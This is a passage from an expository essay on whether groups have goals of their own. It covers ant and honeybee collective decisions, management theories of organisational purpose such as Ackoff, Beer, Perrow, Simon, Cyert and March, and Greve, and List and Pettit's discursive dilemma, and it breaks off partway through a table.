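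The ants' goal was presumably to get food home, not to solve the puzzle. If someone turned the maze round, the ants would probably haul the T back the other way, whereas volunteers who had agreed to take it through the slits would carry on. Lone ants nearly always failed, and a crowd of ants all pulling homeward would have failed too, so the result does not arise from each ant pursuing that goal alone. But individual ants' efforts still matter. According to CORDIS's *Collective cognition in ants augmented by individual consciousness*, ants relying only on collective motion would get stuck in blind alleys, and individual ants that know the way free the group.

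The walls were there from the start, so they are a rather mild disturbance. *Maximal response to a mechanical leader at critical group size*, from July 2025, describes a robot that could push in real time on a load that ants were swinging around a fixed hinge. Reversing the load took a force equal to that of two or three ants. The robot nudged the load toward the nest, as a well-informed newcomer would, and giving way to such an ant is useful, even if it may not seem persistent. A stricter test of persistence would be to drag the load away from the nest, let go, and see whether the group brings it back.

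*Leaderless consensus decision-making determines cooperative transport direction in weaver ants* reports that fluctuations in a group's direction shrank in inverse proportion to the number of carriers, so four times as many ants would cut them to a quarter. If the carriers made independent errors, four times as many ants would only halve the fluctuations. This suggests that the ants influence one another, if only through the object they are holding. The evidence is not conclusive, because the researchers got bigger groups by using heavier objects, which may be harder to jerk about.

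### Clearing a path

Longhorn crazy ants also clear small stones from a load's path before the load arrives. Fonio, Mersch and Feinerman (2025), in *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing*, replaced the stones with beads and pinned the food down so it could not touch the beads. The ants mostly cleared beads about 40 millimetres from the food, on the side facing the nest, and dropped them about 50 millimetres away, which left a fairly open lane. When beads blocked a corridor, a large load took a median of 182 seconds to pass through, compared with 13 seconds when the corridor was empty.

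The disturbance here was a change in the food, which was either a single large piece or a pile of crumbs of the same food. Ants cleared 259 beads in four experiments around the large piece, but only 12 in six experiments around the crumbs. Ants can carry crumbs individually, and scattered beads did not significantly slow ants that were doing so. The group therefore clears a path mostly when it needs one.

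No ant seems to know this. Of 18 ants that cleared beads in one experiment, only eight had touched the food. Scent triggered the clearing. About 97% of the ants that removed a bead had just met a fresh scent mark that another ant had left nearby, and ants returning from a large piece of food leave such marks far more often than ants returning from crumbs. Fonio and colleagues then offered the ants tuna oil, which makes them leave many marks although there is nothing to carry, and some of the ants still cleared beads.

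Fonio and colleagues conclude that the goal-directedness belongs to the group, since individual ants do not represent the purpose of the clearing. This is stronger evidence than the T-shaped load against the explanation given for the geese, because no ant seems to clear the path in order to move the load. But the tuna oil result is also evidence against a group goal. A fresh scent mark usually means that there is a load, much as exposed collagen usually means that there is a wound, and the colony responds to the mark even when there is no load. The experiment does not show the colony correcting this mistake. An ant that has started clearing can continue without further marks, and one ant moved 64 beads in succession.

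### How a honeybee swarm chooses a home

In spring several thousand honeybees leave their hive with the old queen and hang in a cluster nearby while a few hundred scouts look for a new nest site. The goal is for the whole swarm to move together into one good cavity. The scouts begin by disagreeing about where that is, and they settle the matter as follows:

1. A scout finds a site and returns to the cluster.
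2. She performs a waggle dance, which tells other scouts where the site is. Some of them visit it and dance for it too.
3. A scout who meets a bee dancing for a different site may butt her and give a short vibration, called a stop signal. One signal seldom has an immediate effect, but several make her more likely to stop dancing.
4. A bee that has stopped is uncommitted again, so another dancer can recruit her. Scouts also give up on a site of their own accord.
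5. When enough scouts have committed to one site, they form a quorum, and the choice is over. Scouts make a piping sound that prompts the other bees to warm up for flight, and the swarm leaves.

Seeley (2011) and five co-authors, in *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, tested the third step on an island with no natural nest cavities. They gave two swarms, one after the other, a choice between two identical boxes, and marked the scouts at each box with a different colour of paint. They counted the stop signals that dancers received:

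| | From scouts for the other box | From scouts for the same box |
|---|---|---|
| While the swarm was choosing | 213 | 24 |
| After it had chosen | 185 | 210 |

While the swarm was choosing, scouts sent stop signals mainly to dancers for the other box. Afterwards they sent them to dancers for both boxes, roughly in proportion to the number of scouts for each. In two further swarms that had only one box to consider, 26% of dancers received stop signals while the swarm was deciding, compared with 66% when there were two boxes.

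The disturbance was the use of identical boxes, which left the swarm with no better option to agree on. A simplified calculation shows why it matters which scouts receive the signals. Suppose that by chance 40 scouts are dancing for box A and 30 for box B. The A scouts send more signals but have fewer rivals to aim at, so each side loses the same number of dancers, say six. That leaves 34 for A and 24 for B. The 12 silenced bees then follow other dancers, and because A has more of them, about seven join A and five join B. There are now 41 dancers for A and 29 for B. If later losses follow the same pattern, the split is about 47 to 23 after five rounds, and A's lead keeps growing.

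If the scouts butted everyone they met, each side would lose the same proportion of its dancers, and the ratio would stay at four to three. The ratio would also hold if no scout sent signals and all lost interest at the same rate. Discover's *How headbutts and dances give bees a hive mind* reports that the full model built by Seeley and his co-authors also deadlocked without stop signals or with indiscriminate ones, but reached agreement quickly when the two sides silenced each other. *A Design Pattern for Decentralised Decision Making* extends the model to any number of options and lets the rates depend on quality, so that a better site can gain and keep more scouts.

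The scouts reach agreement by interrupting one another, not by each pursuing the same goal alone. A scout pursuing her own choice would go on dancing. The swarm also shows a modest kind of plasticity, since it can end up at either A or B and still be in one place. But a trial with identical boxes tests only whether the swarm can break a tie. To test its persistence, an experimenter could remove the winning box just before take-off and see whether the scouts start again. The general silencing at the end probably makes the swarm less flexible for a while, since a scout who found a much better site then would struggle to advertise it.

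### Ants that ignore a decoy

*Temnothorax* ants also choose new nests collectively. Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, compared whole colonies with isolated ants facing the same choice, so the isolated ants served as the null model. If an ant prefers a darker nest to one with a narrower entrance, adding a third nest that she likes less than either should not change that preference. Isolated ants did change their preference between the two main options after experiencing an unattractive decoy, but colonies did not.

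If the goal is to choose the better of the two nests, the decoy is a disturbance, and only the colony keeps pursuing the goal despite it. A single ranking of the nests explains the colony's choices with and without the decoy, but no fixed ranking explains the isolated ant's choices. By Dennett's test, the colony is therefore easier than the ant to treat as a rational agent.

The explanation may be that ants in a colony make fewer comparisons. National Geographic's *Madness of crowds* reports that colonies can pick the better of two similar nests even if most workers have seen only one. Robinson, Franks and colleagues (2011), in *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making*, found that a model needs only one rule, by which a scout recruits others to a nest if it is good enough and otherwise keeps looking. If ten ants have standards running from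 1 to 10, seven accept a nest of quality 7 and five accept a nest of quality 5. A decoy of quality 2 attracts two ants at most and does not change how any ant judges the other nests.

In *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality*, Yamamoto and Hasegawa (2017) found evidence of such varied standards in another ant, *Myrmica kotokui*, whose colonies also preferred the better of two options. This evidence supports the mechanism, but the study did not repeat the decoy experiment.

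Colonies do not always choose better than individuals. *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult* (Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues, 2013) found that individuals did better when the task was easy. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* (Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues, 2011) gives a reason to expect inconsistent choices from groups too. Recruitment is a form of positive feedback, because each recruit can bring in more. The strength of feedback that gives the best chance of a good choice depends on the number of options, so a group tuned for two options may change its preference when there are three. The paper argues that any group that relies on positive feedback will look irrational under some conditions. The colonies' resistance to decoys therefore applies to certain choices and is not a general property of colonies.

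### Can a whole have a goal that its parts lack?

In *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, Richard Watson argues that a whole can be more of an agent than its parts, even though its behaviour depends entirely on theirs. He measures agency by how well the system resolves "frustrations", or conflicts, between its parts. The system has to accept a short-term loss for a long-term gain, which he calls delayed gratification.

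Suppose two parts can each be in position 0 or 1. Their total frustration is 2 when both are at 0, 3 when they differ, and 0 when both are at 1. If both start at 0 and each moves only when its own move lowers the total, they stay stuck, because any single move raises the total from 2 to 3. To get from 2 to 0, they have to pass through 3 or move together.

Watson thinks a system can acquire this ability through experience, as the relationships among its parts change, without any reward for the system as a whole. If someone repeatedly jolts the two parts and lets them settle, they always settle in matching positions, sometimes both at 0 and sometimes both at 1. A simple habit of repeating what they usually do together would therefore link them. Once they move as a pair, going from 0 to 1 reduces their frustration and going back increases it, so the pair can solve a problem that neither part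 could solve alone.

This account is helpful because it gives experimenters something to look for besides good results. The bees resolve conflicts between scouts, and the ants have to move their T-shaped load indirectly. But the ants' steady pulling comes from fixed rules, and nothing suggests that a carrying team gets better at mazes by changing how its members interact. Homing pigeons may come closer to fitting the account. *Collective route memories emerge through differential forgetting of navigational information*, from March 2026, examines whether larger groups retain a learned route better than smaller ones. But the individual birds do the learning, so better retention would not by itself show that the flock had a goal of its own.

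A sceptic can accept all the results so far and still say that the group goal is only a summary. On this view, natural selection gave each ant a rule about beads and scent marks because colonies with that rule got their food home faster. The rule's function is to clear the path, just as the function of the gecko's colouring is to hide the gecko, but a clear path is not a goal of the colony. *Organisms as Agents of Evolution* (Ball, 2023) describes a similar view of single organisms, on which agency is only a collection of adaptive behaviours.

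Taken as an argument about origins, this would also imply that rats have no goals, because selection shaped their nerve cells too. Few people accept that conclusion. Ball responds similarly to the claim that a whole cannot have goals because its molecules have none. Molecules are not conscious either, but we don't infer that people lack consciousness.

The sceptic does better to ask which description predicts more. In the bead experiment, "the colony wants a clear path for its load" wrongly predicts that ants will not clear beads around tuna oil, while the rule about scent marks correctly predicts that they will. In the nest experiment, "the colony prefers this nest" correctly predicts what happens when a decoy appears, which the behaviour of isolated ants does not predict well. A complete account of how ants behave in a colony would also predict the choice, but a complete account of a rat's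 nerve cells would likewise predict the rat's choices. The group goal is therefore little more than a loose summary in the bead experiment, but it is more than that in the nest experiment.

### Does it matter that the members are sisters?

Ofer Feinerman, who led the puzzle experiment, told the Weizmann Institute that the ants in a nest are sisters with common interests. James Marshall, one of Seeley's co-authors, told Inside Science that individuals in such colonies have the same interests as the group. Workers pass on their genes mainly by helping relatives reproduce, whereas a company's employees have families and careers of their own. Even among insects, these interests do not match perfectly, since honeybee workers eat one another's eggs.

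*Decision Rules and Group Rationality* adds that animal groups get quick, clear feedback on choices that affect their survival, while human groups often wait a long time for ambiguous results. Selection can therefore favour rules that make a colony work well together, such as the bees' habit of silencing rivals, whereas a committee has to invent its rules and may never learn whether they were good.

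A shared interest is not enough to produce goal-directed behaviour in a group. All 26 people holding the T presumably wanted to get it through the slits, but groups that could not talk did worse than individuals, partly because people seem to have backed the move they expected others to choose. The ants benefited from numbers because of how they responded to one another's pulling.

On a strict behavioural account, the members' reasons for cooperating don't matter. If a team of strangers kept a load on course as reliably as a team of sisters, over the same range of disturbances, we would have equally good reason to attribute a goal to each team. But that range has to include temptations to let go. A stranger might do so if it could gain more that way, while a worker ant has much less to gain from deserting. Even a strict behaviourist has to take this into account, because it is a difference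 in possible behaviour.

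## How have accounts of purpose been applied to organisations?

Newspapers report every day that some company wants to enter a market or is trying to cut its costs, even though a company consists mostly of unrelated people who could leave for another job. In the middle of the twentieth century, several writers on management took such statements literally. They thought one could check them by watching what organisations do, an idea they got from a philosopher who had written about minds.

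### From minds to firms

Edgar A. Singer Jr., a philosopher at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in *Mind as an Observable Object* (1911) that consciousness is behaviour, not something we infer from it. In his view, to believe that a creature has a mind is to expect certain further behaviour from it, which more observation may or may not confirm. Tolman later took much the same view of purpose in his dispute with McDougall.

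Singer also wanted to leave room for choice in a world of causes. He said that one thing *produces* another if the first is necessary but not sufficient for the second. An acorn produces an oak, since the oak also needs soil and rain. His student C. West Churchman and Churchman's student Russell Ackoff built on this in *Purposive Behavior and Cybernetics* (1950), where they made choice the criterion for purpose. They said that something has a purpose if it can act in different ways in the same surroundings and each way could produce the same result.

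Ackoff (1971), in *Towards a System of Systems Concepts*, set out the resulting scheme, which he and the psychologist Fred Emery developed at length in *On Purposeful Systems* (1972):

| Type of system | Means | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-maintaining | Each event determines one reaction | Fixed | A heating system with a thermostat |
| Goal-seeking | The system chooses | Fixed | An electronic rat that tries one turn after another until it gets through a maze |
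| Purposive | The system chooses | Varies, but circumstances determine it | A computer that plays noughts and crosses or draughts, whichever it is told to play |
| Purposeful | The system chooses | The system chooses | A person |

A goal-seeking system reaches one outcome by different means. A purposeful system can also change the outcome it pursues while conditions stay the same.

A bakery that orders flour whenever it has fewer than ten sacks is state-maintaining with respect to flour. If it has to sell 1,000 loaves a day and tries a lower price, then longer hours, then a stall at the station, it is goal-seeking. If it makes whatever its parent company orders, bread one month and cakes the next, it is purposive. If it gives up bread to run a cookery school, even though bread was selling as well as ever, it is purposeful.

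The scheme also has some arithmetic. Ackoff defines a system's efficiency in reaching an outcome as

efficiency = Σ P<sub>i</sub>E<sub>i</sub>

where P<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the system chooses course of action i, and E<sub>i</sub> is the probability that this course produces the outcome. Say the bakery sells its 1,000 loaves on half the days when it cuts prices and on three-quarters of the days when it advertises. If it cuts prices 60% of the time and advertises the rest, its efficiency is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75, or 0.6. If it later advertises 80% of the time, its efficiency rises to 0.7. An increase of this kind under unchanging conditions is Ackoff's definition of learning, so an observer could measure Tolman's docility in a firm.

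It is much harder to tell whether a firm has changed its goals or only its means. *Organizational Learning from Performance Feedback* (Greve, 2003) describes how Intel moved from computer memories to microprocessors after losing market share with each new generation of memory. Intel changed its goal if it had been trying to lead the memory market, but only its means if it had been trying to make a profit. Conditions were not constant either, because its competitors were winning. When a firm changes course for no visible reason, an observer can still suspect a hidden change inside it, as Ashby did with his isolated machine. The firm may have a new director, for example.

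Ackoff's definition of a purposeful system requires a variety of ends but no reason for choosing one over another, as his own example shows. One part of the system pursues goal 1 in the first environment and goal 2 in the second, and another part does the reverse. A controller uses random numbers to decide which part to switch on. The whole can pursue either goal in either environment, so by definition it selects its ends and "displays will". A bakery that tossed a coin each morning to decide between baking bread and teaching cookery would also qualify.

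Ackoff defines an organisation as a purposeful system that meets four conditions. At least two of its members must be purposeful and share a purpose, they must divide the work, and they must be able to respond to one another. Some part of the system must also set the desired outcomes, compare results with them and correct any shortfall. Two people with a stalled car meet the first three conditions if one pushes while the other sits at the wheel and tries to start it. Prisoners forced to build a road are not an organisation, because they do not want the road.

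This is stricter than a behavioural account should be, since the prisoners might build exactly the same road as volunteers. It is also unclear how many firms would pass. The bakers may want only their wages and the shareholders only their dividends, though perhaps they all want the bakery to stay in business. Under the last condition, if a few executives decide which outcomes are desirable, the organisation's goal may be nothing more than theirs.

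### Is the purpose of a system what it does?

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant and cybernetician, held that the purpose of a system is what it does. He saw no point in crediting a system with a purpose that it constantly fails to achieve. In *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979) he complained about a car company that moved spare parts between repair shops so slowly that his car broke down in new ways while he waited. The company may have seen this as a system for minimising the money tied up in parts, but Beer saw it as a system for not supplying them. He admitted that the observer attributes the purpose to the system, and *Quality Digest* adds that the observer also decides where the system begins and ends.

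The blog Astral Codex Ten objected that the rule gives absurd results. A cancer hospital may cure two-thirds of its patients, but its purpose is to cure as many as it can. New York's buses emit billions of pounds of carbon dioxide, but their purpose is to carry passengers.

The hospital's deaths are a failure, and the bus company's carbon dioxide is a side effect. Their behaviour after a change can show this. If the hospital gets a better drug, it will use it to cure more people. It won't neglect other patients to keep its cure rate at two-thirds. If the bus company gets electric buses, its emissions will drop and it will do nothing to raise them again. But if half its buses break down, it will try to hire replacements so that it can go back to carrying as many passengers as before.

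A goal can help to predict an organisation's behaviour even if the organisation never reaches it. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (the acronym stands for Beer's rule that "the purpose of a system is what it does") gives the example of an intelligence agency that regularly fails to keep out foreign spies. If we know that the agency is trying to keep them out, we can expect it to question its staff and intercept messages, but we would have no reason to expect either if we considered only what it achieves.

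A system can reliably produce an outcome nobody wants. Ackoff describes a small example in which one device turns on the lights when a room is too dark and another turns them off when it is too bright. The lamps are bright enough to trigger the second device, so the lights go on and off continually. By Beer's rule, this flashing is the system's purpose. But if someone fits dimmer lamps, the flashing stops, and neither device acts to restart it.

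Behavioural accounts of goals are harder to apply to real organisations. Suppose a clinic has a twelve-week waiting list, which its patients, doctors and managers all hate. The managers open the clinic on Saturdays, and the wait drops to eight weeks. Family doctors notice and start referring patients they would previously have told to wait and see. Within a year the wait is back to twelve weeks. The wait has recovered from a disturbance through negative feedback, since a shorter wait leads to more referrals, which lengthen it again.

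Like the ball in the bowl, the wait has only one way of returning, which is through each doctor looking after her own patients. If the clinic limited referrals, the wait would probably stay short. A clinic that secretly wanted a long list, perhaps to justify a bigger budget, would find another way to lengthen it, such as booking unnecessary follow-up appointments. An investigator who saw the wait grow long again by a second and then a third route would have good reason to suspect a hidden goal.

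That is close to the most popular defence of the rule among readers of Astral Codex Ten, which is that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, one should consider whether it has another. This is sensible advice, but it is a much weaker claim than that the purpose *is* what the system does. Another reader argued that people who know a system's results and keep it going have tacitly accepted those results as its real purpose. They may well have accepted the results, but people can accept a result without pursuing it, as the bus company does with its emissions.

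Inferring a purpose from an outcome also depends on choosing the system that produced it. A government's affordable-housing office may make homes slightly cheaper than they would otherwise be, while planning laws, investors and homeowners push prices up. Rising prices are then a result of the whole arrangement, so they can't be used to infer what the office is trying to do.

### Official goals, operative goals and constraints

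The systems theorist Donella Meadows gave a more careful version of Beer's rule. She advised watching a system for a while, and wrote that purposes "are deduced from behavior, not from rhetoric or stated goals". The sociologist Charles Perrow had already made a similar distinction in *The Analysis of Goals in Complex Organizations* (1961), between an organisation's *official* goals, which are those in its charter, annual reports and leaders' speeches, and its *operative* goals, which are the ends its members pursue through its actual policies.

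Perrow's main example was the hospital. Its official goal, to care for the sick, is compatible with almost any budget. Whether it spends a gift on a research laboratory or on beds for poor patients is better evidence of its operative goals. He argued that these goals tend to reflect the interests of whichever group controls the organisation's most difficult task. Trustees dominate when money is hard to raise, doctors when medical skill matters most, and administrators when the work becomes hard to coordinate.

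Perrow's operative goals are a better candidate for an organisation's goals than Beer's purposes, because an organisation can fail to achieve an operative goal. A hospital that builds laboratories, hires scientists and protects their budget in a bad year has research as an operative goal even if the scientists discover nothing. Perrow's distinction also lets an outsider use evidence to dispute the official account without assuming that every bad result is deliberate.

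Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on decision-making in organisations, argued in *On the Concept of Organizational Goal* (1964) that organisations usually look for a course of action that satisfies a set of constraints, rather than one that serves a single goal. One of his examples was animal feed. We could call low cost the goal and the nutritional standards constraints, but we could also fix the price and try to make the feed as nourishing as possible.

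For instance, suppose a firm can make three mixes:

| Mix | Protein | Cost per ton |
|---|---|---|
| A | 18% | £190 |
| B | 19% | £198 |
| C | 20% | £210 |

The firm will choose mix A if it wants the cheapest feed with at least 18% protein, and mix B if it wants the most protein for at most £200. Both mixes satisfy both limits, so if the firm only wants a feed that satisfies them, it may take whichever it thinks of first. In that case, there is no further fact about whether protein or cheapness was "the" goal.

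Simon also separated these constraints from people's motives. A production manager may have taken her job for the salary, but she keeps stocks below a certain level because the job requires it, and her successor will have to do the same. For Simon, an organisation's goals are mostly requirements attached to such roles. This helps explain how a firm whose members have private ambitions can behave consistently. Anyone looking for a firm's goal should therefore expect to find several limits, with a different correction when the firm crosses each one.

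### Targets that move

Richard Cyert and James March, who worked with Simon at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, turned these ideas into the most developed behavioural theory of organisational goals. Their book *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) starts from the premise that only individuals, not groups, have goals. They still needed something to serve as a goal in explaining a firm's decisions, so they supposed that managers, workers, shareholders and others form a coalition and bargain over targets such as those for production, sales and profit. The targets often conflict, and the firm copes by attending to them at different times.

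Each target adapts to experience:

G<sub>t</sub> = a<sub>1</sub>G<sub>t−1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>E<sub>t−1</sub> + a<sub>3</sub>C<sub>t−1</sub>

G is the target, E is the firm's own result, C is the result of comparable firms, and t is the period. The weights a<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>2</sub> and a<sub>3</sub> add up to 1. Suppose a radio station starts with a target of 10% of the local audience, and its weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

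| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 10.0 | 8.6 | 8.1 |
| Own share | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| Rivals' average share | 6.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Result | 2.0 short | 0.6 short | 0.1 above |

The target for year 1 is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 6, or 8.6. The target for year 2 is 0.5 × 8.6 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 7, or 8.1.

A shortfall triggers what Cyert and March call problemistic search. The firm first looks for solutions near the symptom and near what it already does. A station that loses listeners at breakfast will probably replace the breakfast presenter before it reconsiders its music. When the firm meets its target, the search stops, even if much better results are available. In the example, a share of 8.2% ends the search in year 2, though it would have counted as a shortfall in year 1.

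In this theory, the target moves toward actual performance, like a thermostat setting that drifts toward the temperature of the room. A researcher who assumed that the station's target was still 10% would conclude that it had given up. But the target doesn't always move far enough to end the search. If the station's share stayed at 8% and its rivals averaged 10%, the target would settle at 8.8%, and the station would fall short every year.

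General Motors seems to fit this pattern. According to Greve, its share of the American car market fell from 49% in 1980 to below 40% in 1987. It was still the largest car maker in the world, but its managers had come to expect more. It built cars jointly with Toyota, bought stakes in several Asian manufacturers and created a new brand, Saturn. It also continued a factory investment programme that eventually cost $40 billion. That programme is weaker evidence, because the company had announced it in 1979, before the loss of market share had become an obvious problem. Greve also warns that there are enough organisations in the world to find cases supporting almost any theory of why they change.

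### Radio stations and their formats

Greve had tested the theory more systematically in *Performance, Aspirations, and Risky Organizational Change* (1998), using American radio stations. A station's format is the type of programme it broadcasts, such as country music or news. Changing it is risky because old listeners may leave and new ones may not come. Greve estimated two targets for each station, one from its own past audience shares and one from those of other stations in the same market. He examined how the chance of a format change depended on the gap between the station's actual share and each target.

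Stations that did better against their targets were less likely to change format, as the theory predicts. But the response was lopsided, and Greve reports a similar pattern in other kinds of organisational change. Organisations become much less likely to change as their performance rises above the target, whereas an equally large fall below it often makes them only slightly more likely to change.

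*Sticky aspirations*, a later analysis of the radio data, found that stations usually adjust their targets slowly, and more slowly still in competitive markets. This corresponds to a large a<sub>1</sub> in the equation. With weights of 0.8, 0.12 and 0.08, for example, the station's target for year 1 would have dropped only to about 9.4. In a simulation, organisations that adjusted slowly also performed better, and they came to dominate when copies of the strongest organisations replaced the weakest. Adjusting a target slowly may therefore be a sensible response to results that vary by chance.

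INSEAD (2020) reports that Greve later studied shipbuilders to see whether the findings held for larger and older organisations. When they were below their targets, small shipbuilders became less willing to risk expanding their factories, while large ones either became more willing or did not change. The likely reason is that a small firm in trouble is close to bankruptcy. This is consistent with Cyert and March's theory if staying solvent is another target, but predicting what a firm will do then requires knowing which target it is attending to. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, found that the response also depends on which other firms serve as the comparison, especially when performance is above the target.

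A more general weakness is that researchers seldom observe the targets. They usually calculate them from past results and rivals' results, as Greve did. Keum instead took targets from the annual forecasts that managers publish, and found that these differed from the calculated ones. Their ambition depended on outside pressure over resources and the consequences of missing them, neither of which the equation includes.

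*Rationalizing Organizational Change* criticises researchers for repeatedly confirming the theory without comparing it with rational choice. A station with few listeners has little to lose by changing its format, so a manager who weighed up the likely gains and losses might also change it, with no target in mind. The lopsided response counts somewhat against this explanation, which gives no obvious reason for behaviour to change at the station's own past average, but the test depends on how accurately researchers estimate the target.

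### The firm's goal or its managers'?

Even if the theory is right about the targets, it does not specify whose they are. Greve usually attributes them to managers, who he says set their own standards for good performance. Managers may also have personal reasons to care about a shortfall, since many firms pay bonuses for reaching a target. Kacperczyk (2015) argues that researchers have conflated a theory about individuals, who take risks to avoid losses, with one about organisations, which change when they perform badly. A mutual fund that falls behind could change its investments because the company needs better results or because its manager is worried about her career.

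Observing only the fund may not settle this. Gehring and Marx (2023) point out in *Group Actors* that a hierarchical organisation can hand its collective decisions to one or a few people at the top. If the manager of a radio station chooses its format, we would expect the same change whether the station or the manager wanted more listeners. The explanation given for the geese was that each would have headed for the marsh alone, and here the same kind of explanation needs only the manager. A voting committee is easier to separate from its members, because different majorities can reach the same decision, and the decision may stay the same when one member replaces another.

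The format studies therefore show that firms behave as if they had targets, but not that the targets belong to the firms. General Motors provides a little evidence for the stronger claim. The company had dominated the world's car industry since the 1920s, and Greve traces its managers' expectations in the 1980s to that record. Few if any of those managers can have worked there in the 1920s, so the standard had outlasted the people who first held it, as one would expect from Simon's account of roles. But a newcomer who cared only about his own reputation could also have read the old sales figures and adopted the same standard as his own.

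## Does a group need attitudes and decision procedures of its own?

If a company pursued something that the people running it did not individually want, it would give better evidence of a goal of its own than General Motors did. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that ordinary ways of voting can lead a group to do this. They also think that a group needs attitudes of its own, roughly like beliefs and desires, to count as an agent.

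### States that represent and states that motivate

In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit define an agent as a system with states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and a capacity to act on both. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, gives the example of a robot that stands fallen bottles upright on a table. The robot has to detect where a bottle is and whether it has fallen. It also needs a disposition to set the bottle upright, and wheels and levers to do it with. Pettit does not require the representing state to be made of anything in particular, but he infers that there must be one, because the robot could not cope with bottles of different shapes in different places unless it registered the differences.

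This is a representational account, but not a demanding one. A thermostat registers the temperature too, so Pettit can exclude very simple things only by a difference of degree. He says a sunflower following the sun is not an agent, because the changes it copes with are too slight.

Pettit applies a similar test to groups. If some people on a beach form a human chain to reach a drowning child, they act together, but he denies that they are a group agent. Nothing in the group's organisation determines what it would have done if there had been a life raft, or if everyone had been out hiking and the child had been in danger on a crumbling cliff. We could only work out what such helpful individuals would probably do. A company or a church, by contrast, has standing procedures for deciding how to pursue its aims in new circumstances.

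### Three judges and one contract

The best-known argument that groups have attitudes of their own comes from a puzzle about courts, which List and Pettit (2002) took from legal scholars and generalised in *Aggregating sets of judgments*. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Legally, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

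| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons well, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Two judges believe there was a contract and two believe there was a breach, but only judge 3 believes both. This kind of conflict between majority votes occurs in 6 of the 64 possible patterns of votes on the first two questions, or about 9% of cases if each judge is equally likely to answer yes or no to each question.

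If the court votes on the conclusion alone, the defendant is not liable. If it votes on the premises and draws the conclusion from the results, he is liable, although two of the three judges think he isn't. List and Pettit call this choice the discursive dilemma. A group can follow the majority of its members on every question and risk contradicting itself, or stay consistent and sometimes overrule a majority.

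In their other example, three employees own a company and have to decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to buy it only if the danger is serious, the guard would work, and they can afford the loss. Each employee doubts a different one of these conditions, so all three oppose the purchase. But two of the three accept each condition, so if the company decides by majority vote on each condition, it will buy a guard that none of its owners wants to buy.

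The questions may come up at different times. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. If it must decide in September whether to cut other spending, its earlier votes limit what it can consistently say, whatever its members think by then.

### Why no simple voting rule avoids the problem

Perhaps majority voting is to blame, and a cleverer rule would do better. List and Pettit proved that no rule can meet a short list of apparently reasonable conditions. They assumed a group of at least two people who judge at least the propositions P, Q, "P and Q", and the negation of "P and Q". Each member's judgments are consistent, complete (for each proposition and its negation, the member accepts one or the other) and deductively closed (the member accepts whatever follows from what he or she already accepts). The group's judgments must have the same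 three properties. The rule for getting from the members' judgments to the group's must also satisfy three conditions:

1. **Universal domain.** The rule works for every possible combination of such judgments.
2. **Anonymity.** It treats all members alike, so nothing changes if two of them swap opinions.
3. **Systematicity.** The group's judgment on a proposition depends only on what members think of that proposition, and it depends on this in the same way for every proposition.

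The judges' case is enough to prove the result for a group of three. Anonymity and systematicity mean that only the number of supporters can matter, and that the same number must have the same effect for every proposition. P (the contract), Q (the breach) and the negation of "P and Q" each have two supporters, so the group must accept all three or none of them. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the group accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", but then it must also accept P, which contradicts the assumption that it accepts none of the three. In larger odd-numbered groups, the three propositions can also have equal support. In an even-numbered group, half the members can accept "P and Q" while the other half deny it, so the group must accept both "P and Q" and its negation, or neither.

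A group can avoid the impossibility result by giving up one of the conditions. A dictator violates anonymity. Voting only on the premises violates systematicity, because the group then treats the conclusion differently from the premises. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, gave up universal domain instead. Suppose the members can stand in a line so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side of all those who say no. With an odd number of members, the majority always agrees with the person in the middle, whose judgments are consistent, so the group's judgments are consistent too. The three judges cannot line up this way, because each of them is alone on one of the three questions and would have to stand at an end of the line, which has only two ends.

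Other theorems use conditions closer to those of the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved a similar result about combining preferences. These conditions rule out dictators but do not require equal votes. According to *Propositionwise judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2009), whether any rule can satisfy them depends on how the propositions are connected.

### Whose attitude is it?

Pettit recommends a "straw vote" procedure. The group votes on each question in turn and checks each result against its earlier ones. If the results conflict, the members discuss which one to give up. The judges could give up the finding that there was a contract, give up the finding that it was breached, or find the defendant liable after all. Whichever they choose, the court ends up with a view that a majority of its members voted against, and the votes do not determine which one. Pettit concludes that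 such a group has to make up its own mind.

The argument shows that a group's view on a question can differ from its members' view on it, but not that the group's view depends on anything beyond its members. If the court votes on the premises, the verdict follows from the six votes. If it uses a straw vote, the judges themselves discuss the matter and decide what to give up. The court's attitudes are therefore its own in the sense that its members may not share them, but they don't come from a separate mind.

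This is still useful for a behavioural account, because the members' own preferences can serve as a null model. Suppose the three employees buy the safety guard, look for another supplier when the first goes bankrupt, and repair the guard when it breaks. The company is persistently pursuing something that every owner would have voted against. The owners probably do want the guard now, but only because the company decided on it and they want to respect its decision, much as the soldier wants the hill because of his orders. An observer would need to see the ballots as well as the purchase to find this out.

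### A spokesperson who can make promises

In 2023 Pettit listed five elements of group agency, which go well beyond voting:

| Element | What it requires | What behaviour can show |
|---|---|---|
| Flexibility | The group pursues its goals in varied circumstances | Nearly everything, if someone varies the circumstances |
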